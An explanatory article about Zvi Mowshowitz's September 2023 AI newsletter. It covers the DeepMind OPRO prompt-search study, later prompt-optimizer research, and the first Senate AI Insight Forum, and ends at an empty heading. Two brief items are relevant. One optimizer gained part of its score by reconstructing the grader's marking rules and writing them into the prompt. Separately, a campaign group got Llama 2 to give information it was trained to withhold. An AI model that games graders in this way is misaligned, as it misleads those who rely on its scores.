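# AI #29 "Take a Deep Breath" and the week of the first Senate AI Insight Forum, September 2023

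## AI in September 2023 and the newsletter that recorded it

*AI #29: Take a Deep Breath* is the 14 September 2023 issue of a weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The title comes from a Google DeepMind experiment in which language models searched for better prompts. An instruction to take a deep breath worked especially well for Google's PaLM 2 model on school mathematics. The Decoder's *Even a chatbot has to take a breather from time to time* (2023) called the wording "curious". On 13 September, the heads of the largest technology companies attended the first of the US Senate's nine closed meetings on AI, the Insight Forums. ChatGPT, which had brought AI to most people's attention, was less than ten months old.

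### The models of that month

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical settings, called parameters, to make the correct piece more likely. A prompt is the text a user gives the trained model. The model predicts the next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the response is complete.

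A network with only this training tends to be as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers therefore add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the best one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the second network scores highly. This makes a model much easier to use, but may make it worse at some tasks. A week after AI #29, people found that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with relatively little of this training played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player. Mowshowitz suspected that RLHF had made earlier models worse at chess.

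OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the strongest model the public could use. Anthropic had released Claude 2 in July, and Google had been running its chatbot, Bard, on PaLM 2 since May. Meta's Llama 2, also released in July, was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its parameters, run it on their own machines and retrain it.

*AI #27*, the newsletter's issue of 31 August 2023, reproduced a comparison of models on factual accuracy in summaries. Each model had to choose between two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 scored 85.5%, against 84% for people in earlier research. The largest Llama 2 scored 81.7% and the middle one 58.9%. GPT-3.5 scored 67.0% and had a strong tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The same bias was so severe in the smallest Llama 2 that it scored below chance. On this task, then, a free model came within four points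 of the best commercial one, at a much lower cost. Mowshowitz concluded more broadly that every method had an error rate of at least 15% and that summaries "flat out are not reliable". But GPT-4's error rate was 14.5%, and the test had models choose between two answers, not write summaries, so it is better evidence for the ranking of the models than for his conclusion.

Many people were waiting for Gemini, Google's reply to GPT-4. *AI #27* relayed reports that Google would have put five times GPT-4's training computation into it by the end of the year and twenty times by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz's reaction was "that's it?", since he would have expected at least that much from a company of Google's size. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave an 82% chance of a release in 2023. The same issue relayed a claim that OpenAI might release GPT-5 as early as December,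 to which traders gave a 13% chance. Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 but held back the largest version until February 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

In between, things were fairly quiet. A week before AI #29, Mowshowitz agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that the field was in a bit of a lull, with companies building GPT-4 and Claude 2 into more products but capabilities advancing more slowly than he had expected.

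### The political calendar

Political debate over AI was active. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, it published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did.

On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at a Senate hearing. Mowshowitz reported that week in *AI #12* that Altman had asked for national and international regulation, including licences that a government could revoke for sufficiently capable models. Draft rules were also circulating in Europe, and Mowshowitz thought they would have amounted to a ban on open source models and on API access, which lets one company's software send prompts to another company's model.

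On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the most capable models.

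Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented his SAFE Innovation framework on 21 June. It set out broad aims for legislation, such as security and accountability, but did not include a bill. Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings would be too slow for AI and promised to hold the Insight Forums in the autumn. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to have their models tested before release and to protect the models' parameters from theft. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, the day before the first forum. Britain had also set up a taskforce on advanced AI and invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

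None of these steps created a legal duty, and the people behind them wanted different things. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay published on Schneier on Security that October, describes "battles among deeply divided factions" beneath the public warnings about AI. One camp feared far-future dangers that sound like science fiction, another was alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes already in circulation, and some of the rest were motivated by business revenue. An AI company, a civil-rights group and a researcher worried about extinction could all ask a senator for regulation in September 2023 but want incompatible laws.

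### Mowshowitz and his weekly

Mowshowitz is a former trader and former professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. He wrote long, regular summaries of the Covid-19 pandemic before starting a numbered weekly series on AI in February 2023. He publishes the series on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and sends it out by email.

The order of topics hardly changes from issue to issue. Mowshowitz describes it as starting with what language models do or fail to do for their users, moving on to everyday harms and new products, and ending with catastrophic risk and the argument about it. He calls the first part "mundane utility", meaning ordinary usefulness, such as a summary, a piece of code or a lunch order. The word "mundane" contrasts these uses with the catastrophic risks at the end of the issue. He likewise calls fraud and lost jobs "mundane harms", as opposed to extinction.

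The headings recur from week to week, and most are jokes. The contents list of *AI #27* has 25 entries, including "Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon" for fakes and spam, "They Took Our Jobs" for employment and "The Quest for Sane Regulations" for policy. Two paired headings near the end are "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone". Under each heading, Mowshowitz gives links or quotations and comments on each in anything from one word to several paragraphs. When a news site warned that errors in AI-written mushroom guides on Amazon could kill a reader, he looked up the three books it had linked, found that they had two customer reviews in total, and decided that if this was the worst example, "so far things are pretty much fine".

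Mowshowitz is much more worried about future AI. He thinks that AI more capable than humans may well kill everyone, says so in nearly every issue, and judges policies largely by whether they make that less likely. He also doubts that one technical fix would be enough. In a July 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he complained that many people treat alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, as "some sort of weird Boolean", either off or on. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he told the career advice organisation that its guidelines on jobs at AI companies were "very wrong". He said a safety role was reasonable if the applicant had checked that the laboratory was doing real safety work and if the work would not end up making models more capable.

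Mowshowitz called AI #29 "the shortest AI weekly to date" and hoped to set a new standard. He wished his readers a happy new year, as Rosh Hashanah began the following evening. The practical part covers the DeepMind prompts, a tool that translates a video of someone speaking and matches their lips to the new language, and a way to find a Taco Bell order of about 1,000 calories. The business news includes $200 million for Imbue, a start-up that wanted to build models that reason and act without a human in the loop, and a new OpenAI office in Dublin. Mowshowitz thought the office was an odd choice because a physical presence in the EU would make it harder for OpenAI to dispute EU jurisdiction.

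Mowshowitz explains one research item in detail. It is about "grokking", in which a network that seems to have only memorised its training examples starts, much later, to solve new ones. In the account he summarised, training builds two solutions in the network at once. The memorised solution forms first and does very well on the training examples. The general solution forms more slowly but is more efficient, producing more confident predictions for the same effort, and with enough data, training eventually shifts the network to it.

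The rest of the issue is mostly argument with the critic Gary Marcus over what GPT-4 could do, with people who want AI to go faster, and with the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton's talk on "AI succession" was the first item in a new column about people who would accept the replacement of humanity.

Mowshowitz gave his opinion of the Senate forum in AI #30, a week after AI #29. The regulation section of AI #29 is about a report from a workshop on the EU's coming AI Act.

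Mowshowitz has continued the series. His *Don't Worry About the Vase* archive lists AI #165 under 23 April 2026, 136 issues and 136 weeks after AI #29. By then he was also publishing several other long posts a week, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* introduced him as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle".

### How far to trust it

Mowshowitz himself lists many of the newsletter's weaknesses. He does not check every fact, because he wants to publish quickly and keep everything free to read. He shortens quotations, corrects their typing errors and changes their paragraph breaks, usually without marking the changes, and he advises readers to check the original where the wording matters. He corrects the online version first, so the email sent to subscribers may contain mistakes since fixed on the website. He also lets people take a remark off the record after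 they have made it, which most journalists do not. This probably makes people more candid with him, and it means that he may know things he cannot print.

While reporting on Gemini in *AI #27*, Mowshowitz mentioned in passing that he had long held more Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock than a neutral portfolio would. The holdings are, if anything, at odds with his wish for slower AI development, and there is no sign that they biased his coverage, but readers should know about them when weighing his forecasts for Google.

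The comments under an issue are the best check on it. A week before AI #29, Mowshowitz remarked that stories of voice-cloning fraud always seemed to end with "I almost fell for it" and never with a loss. A reader replied with a Reuters report from May 2023 about a victim in China who had lost a lot of money. Commenters on AI #29 made two corrections that mattered more.

The first concerns genetics. Commenting on an article that called for control of AI, Mowshowitz wrote that the Asilomar conference had banned recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, and that the ban "still effectively stands to this day". A commenter replied that they had done such research that very day. It needs approval from a biosafety committee, which at the commenter's university takes about a month and passes nearly everything that is not plainly insane. The history supports the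 commenter. Scientists paused some of these experiments in 1974, and the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules under which the work could resume. The mistake matters because people use Asilomar as a precedent for AI. It is a precedent for a short pause followed by routine review. A ban that had held for half a century against strong commercial incentives would have been more encouraging to anyone who wants to halt AI.

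The second correction came from Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. AI #29 reported Evans as claiming that training GPT-4 would now cost only about $20 million on H100s, Nvidia's best AI chips at the time, plus another $20 million for a team of experts. Mowshowitz did not believe it, because nobody except OpenAI had built such a model. Evans explained in the comments that he had been repeating an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. He added that other reasonable definitions of the cost could easily give a figure five times as high, or $100 million. Altman had said in April 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than that. Evans also agreed with the objection that if money were enough, more companies would already have a model as good as GPT-4. He had been thinking of what another model of that size would cost a leading laboratory, which already owns the chips and employs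 the people.

Both original statements still stand in the copy of AI #29 that carries these comments.

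## The prompt "take a deep breath" and the method that found it

The newsletter's title comes from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), a DeepMind paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a language model could search for good solutions to a problem just by reading a list of earlier attempts and their scores. They called the method OPRO, for Optimization by PROmpting, and mostly used it to look for prompts.

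Researchers already knew that a prompt's wording affected a model's answers. A model that answers a word problem immediately has to get the number right in one go. If it writes out the intermediate steps first, it predicts the answer from text that includes those steps. Prompting a model to do this is called step-by-step or chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did it by adding "Let's think step by step". They compared 16 wordings and found that the ones encouraging reasoning helped, but left open how to create better ones automatically.

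### How OPRO searches

The best-known run used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. In one problem, Beatrix has 30 books, Alannah has 20 more than Beatrix, and Queen has a fifth more than Alannah. The answer is their total, 140.

OPRO has two roles for language models, an optimizer and a scorer, and one model can fill both. The optimizer writes short instructions, and the scorer attempts problems with each instruction added to the text. Neither model's parameters change.

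Each step starts with a prompt to the optimizer, called the meta-prompt. It lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, and includes three sample problems with their answers. A marker in each problem shows where the instruction will go. The meta-prompt ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

The researchers ran this prompt eight times per step, with enough randomness to get varied instructions. The scorer then used each new instruction to answer the same 3.5% of the training set, about 260 problems, and the instruction's score was the percentage it got right. The researchers added the new instructions to the list and kept the best 20 for the next step. A full run of 200 steps therefore produced up to 1,600 instructions and roughly 400,000 answers.

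Yang and colleagues also tested changes to the loop. It did worse when they removed the scores or the sample problems, or listed the best instructions first. They suspect that the order matters because a model's output depends more on text near the end of its prompt. In another test, they had the optimizer write 50 instructions at once, without feedback, and none beat the starting phrase. With feedback, the loop found an instruction much better than that phrase within its first 48 attempts.

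### The GSM8K run

The scorer in this run was PaLM 2-L, a large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the optimizer was a version of the same model with extra training to follow instructions. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% at step 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% at step 6. The "take a deep breath" prompt appeared at step 107 and scored 80.2%. That was two points higher than the prompt found about 100 steps earlier, or about five more problems solved in the sample of 260.

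Yang and colleagues then tested instructions on the 1,319 test problems. The table gives PaLM 2-L's scores, including its scores with the best instructions from other optimizers. One of the older prompts comes from Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a 2022 method in which a language model wrote instructions and then reworded the best-scoring ones.

| Text at the start of the answer | Who wrote it | Test accuracy (%) |
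|---|---|---|
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L | 80.2 |
| "Break this down." | PaLM 2-L | 79.9 |
| "A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach…" | GPT-3.5 | 78.5 |
| "Let's do the math!" | instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L | 76.3 |
| "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking…" | GPT-4 | 74.5 |
| "Let's think step by step." | people | 71.8 |
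| "Let's solve the problem." | people | 60.8 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | a language model, through APE | 58.8 |
| nothing | | 34.0 |

### What the phrase did

The popular version of this result is that telling a chatbot to take a deep breath makes it better at maths. Mowshowitz called the phrase the strongest AI-generated "custom instruction" and recommended it to his readers.

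The scorer, PaLM 2-L, was a raw model trained to continue text, with no training in following instructions. The researchers placed the phrase after the question, at the start of the answer, so the model was continuing a solution that already opened with those words. Such openings are probably followed by careful working more often than by a bare number, though Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote instructions in these experiments but never served as scorers, so the paper has no evidence that the phrase helps ChatGPT.

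The scorer most like a chatbot was text-bison, a PaLM 2 model with instruction training. It already scored 56.8% with no instruction, so there was less room for improvement. The optimizer that had found "take a deep breath" for PaLM 2-L now produced a chatty paragraph about working together and giving hints. This scored 64.4%, the same as "Let's think step by step" and below the APE prompt at 65.6%. GPT-4's best prompt scored 62.7%. The highest score, 68.5%, came from text-bison's own prompt, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", which is very similar to the existing "Let's think step by step".

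Even on PaLM 2-L, the "take a deep breath" prompt solved only about four more of the 1,319 test problems than "Break this down." A score near 80% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.1 points, several times the gap, so the two prompts are effectively tied. Yang and colleagues also chose the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, which inflates all the OPRO results a little but is unlikely to explain the whole eight-point lead over "Let's think step by step".

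Prompts with similar meanings can also score very differently. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." combines the two but scored 49.4%, 22 points below the first. The score of "take a deep breath" may therefore come from an accident of wording rather than from its meaning.

The best evidence for the phrase is that it also raised scores on problems the search had never used. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, it scored 95.3%, against 87.5% for the best human-written prompt. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it scored 54.3%, against 44.9% for the best human-written prompt and 48.4% for the APE prompt. So PaLM 2-L did better at maths with this opening, but these results don't show whether other models would.

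The search also overfitted, meaning some instructions worked better on the sample than on new problems. With text-bison as scorer, training accuracy on GSM8K climbed to 70.1%, but the best test score from that optimizer was 64.4%. Yang and colleagues also ran OPRO on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with at most 50 training examples per task. Its instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison, but training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. They argue that overfitting does little harm if every candidate overfits by a similar amount, because the ranking stays the same. In two experiments with a held-out validation set, validation scores did rise and fall with training scores.

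### Other models and other problems

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K search with each model as both optimizer and scorer. The search raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro from 71.3% with "Let's think step by step" to 76.9%. On three of four smaller open-weight models, OPRO's instruction did worse than the standard phrase. The search produced "The correlation is present" for both the smallest and the largest Llama 2. Compared with the standard phrase, this meaningless opening raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered the largest model's by 11.4. The Gemini search took 21 hours, compared with four to evaluate the standard phrase. The extra time may be worthwhile for a prompt that a company will use millions of times, but not for one needed only for an afternoon.

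Yang and colleagues also applied OPRO to the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. The optimizer began with five random routes and their lengths, and proposed up to eight new routes per step. GPT-4 found the best route on all five 10-city problems, in fewer than ten steps on average. It succeeded on two of five problems with 20 cities and none with 50, where its routes were 11% too long on average, compared with 133% for GPT-3.5 and 9.8% for a simple hand-written rule called farthest insertion. Across the mathematical tests, the models sometimes made up values they should have calculated, or repeated an old solution and labelled it new. Yang and colleagues did not intend OPRO to replace specialised solvers.

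Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, found a similar pattern with OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One task was to divide a power budget among radio channels to send the most data. With 90 channels, o4-mini gave a valid answer about half the time. Gemini did so more than half the time with up to 170 channels, but found no optimal answer with 190 or more.

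Many of the mistakes were in execution. In one case with a budget of 60, o4-mini's allocation had the right pattern but totaled 60.45. On larger problems, the models often returned a list of the wrong length. With up to five attempts and feedback after each, Gemini gave valid answers more than 90% of the time at 200 channels. Guo and Bereyhi recommend letting the language model interpret the problem and propose solutions while ordinary software checks and refines them. Neither model was among the strongest by October 2026, so the exact limits will soon be out of date. The advice should remain useful for longer, because a conventional solver does this task exactly and in milliseconds.

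### What step-by-step prompting still adds

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared step-by-step prompting with direct answers for 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, step-by-step prompting made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

Developers then trained models to reason step by step without being prompted. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Other developers quickly followed. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, models used such strategies only when prompted at the start of 2025, but soon most new ones used them by default.

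Prompting a model to reason in steps helps little when it already writes them out. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three models on GSM8K with and without "Let's think step by step". With the phrase, Mathstral, a small model specialised in maths, rose from 83.8% to 86.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 88.6% to 90.9%. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B gained far more, rising from 67.3% to 81.4%.

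One of their examples, a problem about mixing two fruit drinks, shows why. The right answer is 15 litres of water. Mathstral worked through the quantities and got 15. Llama first answered 16, reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then went back to 16. All three models are small and date from 2024, so the gain on the best models of 2026 may well be even smaller.

Worked examples in the prompt, the original form of the technique, have held up less well. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that on strong models such as Qwen2.5, examples no longer improved reasoning beyond a plain step-by-step prompt and mainly taught the model the expected format. In the tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral scored at most 74.2% when given examples from the dataset, almost ten points below its score with no help. DeepSeek's researchers raised a similar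 concern about models trained to reason. However, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that examples still improve such models and reduce their overthinking.

Step-by-step prompting can still make a large difference in some cases. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports that a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% on one level of a spatial reasoning test but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points on the same level. At the hardest level, the reasoning often broke the strict data format the test required, and the share of valid outputs from Mistral-7B fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

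A blog post, *Emotion prompts don't help. Reasoning does*, reports a broader but rougher test across 40 models. "Think step by step" was the only variant that improved overall accuracy, by 3.5 points, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Praise, threats and offers of $500 did not help. "Take a deep breath" has had little direct testing since 2023. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) includes a version of it among many prompts for Mistral-7B. In one test, the model got three out of ten questions right both with and without it, but ten questions are far too few to show whether it helps.

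By late 2026, users could choose the amount of reasoning with a setting instead of searching for the right phrase. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and produced about 2.5 times as much output. The 9.2-point gain is about the same as the lead "take a deep breath" had over "Let's think step by step" in 2023.

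### Prompt optimizers after OPRO

OPRO showed its optimizer how well each instruction had scored, but not what had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues tried giving the optimizer problems that the scorer model had answered incorrectly, saw little change, and suggested trying richer feedback next.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) took this route. Its optimizer runs a prompt on a few problems and collects the model's reasoning and any comments from the grader, such as a program's error message. A language model uses these to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same problems, it joins the pool of candidate prompts. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one problem, so a useful trick can survive in a prompt with a poor average score.

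The resulting prompts are much longer and more specific than "Break this down." In one system, a model had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded its one-line prompt into a page of advice, including a tip to search for the whole region when the question is about the region but the summary gives the population of a small parish. GEPA's aggregate gain across its tests was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the previous leading optimizer. On a small Qwen model, it also beat a form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

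Results from 2026 are much less impressive. In *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved on rival optimizers by at most 2.16 points on average. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) found no benefit over a plain prompt on GPT-4o-mini, which was an old model by then. Optimized prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3% over six datasets, compared with 74.5% for the plain prompt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimized prompt's advantage often disappears on another task or another model. Edits that made prompts more complicated tended to go with worse results in maths, while step-by-step edits went with better results in logical and sequential reasoning.

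*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) is the most useful of these studies because it separates cases where a better prompt can help from cases where it can't. Four kinds of optimizer produced no significant gain on Qwen3.8-Flash, a strong reasoning model. Yang and Li argue that prompts can fix misunderstandings about format and procedure, but can't supply missing knowledge or make room for an answer that a length limit cuts off. On 190 difficult science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds and found no rewrite worth keeping. Yang and Li's explanation fits the earlier successes fairly well, since GEPA's one-line starting prompt left out a lot of information the model needed for its task. Some of their other comparisons used only 20 test examples, so they could have missed small gains.

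### Mowshowitz's forecast

In AI #29, Mowshowitz wrote that the medium-term outcome would "doubtless" be that language models write the prompts, other language models decide which prompt suits the situation, and the output is used "without a human checking first".

The first part came true within two years. In GEPA's search system, one model writes the instructions, another follows them to write a query, and the software runs the query. No person needs to read any of it. This is close to the "giant inscrutable web of instructions" that Mowshowitz imagined.

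He was less accurate about how prompts would be chosen. OPRO and GEPA pick prompts by their scores on sample problems, so people still have to provide the problems and decide what counts as a good answer. The router in OpenAI's GPT-5 is probably the closest thing to a fresh choice for each situation, but it chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, not between prompts. His forecast also left out how much less the wording would matter once models reasoned by default.

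Yang and Li point out that existing optimizers put forward their best-scoring prompt without comparing it with the original, which can leave users with a worse prompt. In three of five runs on a financial task, one search method ended with prompts scoring about 0.13, compared with 0.67 for the original. On GPT-6, GEPA gained 0.14 on a financial task, but about a quarter of that came from reconstructing the grader's marking rules and writing them into the prompt. Yang and Li's remedy is also automatic. It tests both prompts on problems that the search has not used and keeps the original unless the new one scores higher.

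## The first Senate AI Insight Forum and what Congress did next

On 12 September 2023, the day before the forum, a Senate subcommittee held a public hearing on how to regulate AI. Its chairman, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had published a framework for a law a few days earlier. Under the framework, a new independent body would license companies that developed the most sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that the body could audit a system for harms before granting a licence. The framework would also let people sue over harm from AI and deny AI companies the legal shield that websites have for what their users post.

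Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported the plan. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned the senators against half measures such as transparency rules on their own. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told them that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. Two other Senate committees also held AI hearings that week, on transparency and on government purchasing.

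The eight companies that joined the White House's voluntary commitments on 12 September were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The commitments included telling users when content was AI-generated. IBM, Nvidia and Palantir were all represented at the forum the next day (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). A company that broke a White House commitment could still sell its models, whereas the Blumenthal-Hawley plan would have required developers to hold a licence to operate.

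On the morning of the 13th, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave her most important speech of the year, the annual State of the Union, to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. She read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, and proposed an international panel of experts modeled on the UN's climate panel. Mowshowitz praised the speech. Von der Leyen gave no estimate of the risk herself, and the EU's AI Act, which she was promoting, dealt mostly with more ordinary harms.

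### Inside the room

Senators Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, hosted the forum in Washington a few hours later. In *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders*, Senator Young's office (2023) listed Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the 22 guests. Bill Gates, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also came.

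The guests from organised labour included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Maya Wiley spoke for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Tristan Harris for the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design. Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, was the only academic. Miller estimated that about 60% of the speakers were well-known figures from technology companies.

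Schumer had invited all 100 senators. He told reporters that more than 60 came to the morning session, according to Axios, while Miller puts the figure above 65. Each guest had three minutes to speak on any topic, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. The other senators could listen but not ask questions. The forum was closed to the press and the public, so almost everything known about the day comes from the hosts, the guests and leaks.

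Schumer asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and every hand went up. He described this as a message that Congress had to act. The message was weak because the question left out everything the guests disagreed about. Krishna raised his hand but also told the room he opposed licensing. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) explained in an earlier report that day, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, that Microsoft supported licensing, whereas IBM wanted rules for particular risky uses of AI. One attendee told the reporters that there was broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, which is probably the most specific thing the room agreed on.

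The guests also disagreed about who should regulate AI. Some wanted a new federal agency. Others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has little power to enforce them. Schumer called this one of the biggest questions still to answer. Musk, who had asked for "a referee", expected Congress to create an agency.

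Harris and Zuckerberg clashed over open-weight models. Harris said that his organisation had got Meta's Llama 2 to give dangerous information that Meta had trained it to withhold. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online. Mowshowitz retorted that people could also replace Facebook by walking over to their friends and talking to them. His comparison shows that convenience matters, but not how much more help Llama 2 gave than a search engine in 2023. The more lasting problem for Zuckerberg's position is that if a later version gave serious help to a would-be attacker, Meta could not recall or fix the copies people had already downloaded.

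### The closed door

Schumer wanted the forums to "supercharge" the Senate's committees by giving senators of both parties the same grounding before they wrote any bills. He told Axios in *CEOs tell senators* that his model was the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking. Several committees had worked on that law with bipartisan support. A private session also gives senators less reason to perform for the cameras. Mowshowitz was glad that the guests did the talking.

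Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" and complained that senators could not ask questions. Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and said the executives should testify in public. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the people in the room were worth a combined $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the broader public. Some reporters described the event as scripted theatre. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall writing to Schumer in June 2023 to support a bipartisan law and object to off-the-record meetings.

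The critics have the stronger argument. Privacy would have been justified if the executives had said things they would not say in public, but the reported positions are the ones their companies already held. IBM and Microsoft had made their views on licensing public, and Zuckerberg's prepared remarks reached reporters the same day. The public hearing on the 12th, by contrast, has a full transcript, so anyone can check what Smith and Dally told the senators.

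Schumer said that later forums could be public, but all nine were private. The later guest lists were more varied. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a guest at the fourth forum, was unhappy that the first and most visible forum had been unbalanced, but glad that the organisers had invited a wider range of people afterwards.

### Who noticed the extinction risk

Mowshowitz was happy that everyone was talking. But he wrote a week later that there was "no sign that anyone involved noticed we might all die", and that concerns had stayed mundane.

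This is wrong as a description of the guests. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that afternoon that Musk and Schmidt had raised existential risk in the discussion. Musk told reporters outside that AI was a risk to all of civilisation, and Schumer mentioned the "doomsday scenarios" raised in the room. Altman and Gates had signed the extinction statement, and "guarding against doomsday scenarios" had been on Schumer's list of forum topics since June.

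Mowshowitz was more accurate about the day's priorities. Miller's list of topics covers elections and deepfakes, high-risk applications, jobs, national security and privacy. Gates had signed the statement but talked about feeding the hungry. Raji said she had tried to emphasise harms that were already happening. Nobody is reported to have proposed a measure aimed specifically at extinction, although a licensing body could have been one.

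The subject got its own session on 6 December, at the eighth forum. Schumer opened it by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". These are their probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that he doesn't find an exact number useful, because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette are both unacceptable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question, calling doom "a decision problem" because the people giving the odds can also change them. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the risk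 in the same range as other unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

Russell also said that several guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. This claim rests on one man's memory of a closed meeting. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI were both there, but Miller's account doesn't include their answers. Even if the pattern is real, the belief may have come before the financial interest, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it.

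Schumer, the Senate's leader, took extinction seriously enough to ask about it, which readers of Mowshowitz's verdict in September would not have expected. But few of his colleagues heard the answers. More than 60 senators had come to see Musk and Zuckerberg. Besides the hosts, Miller lists only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla as attending any part of the session on doom.

### From nine forums to a roadmap

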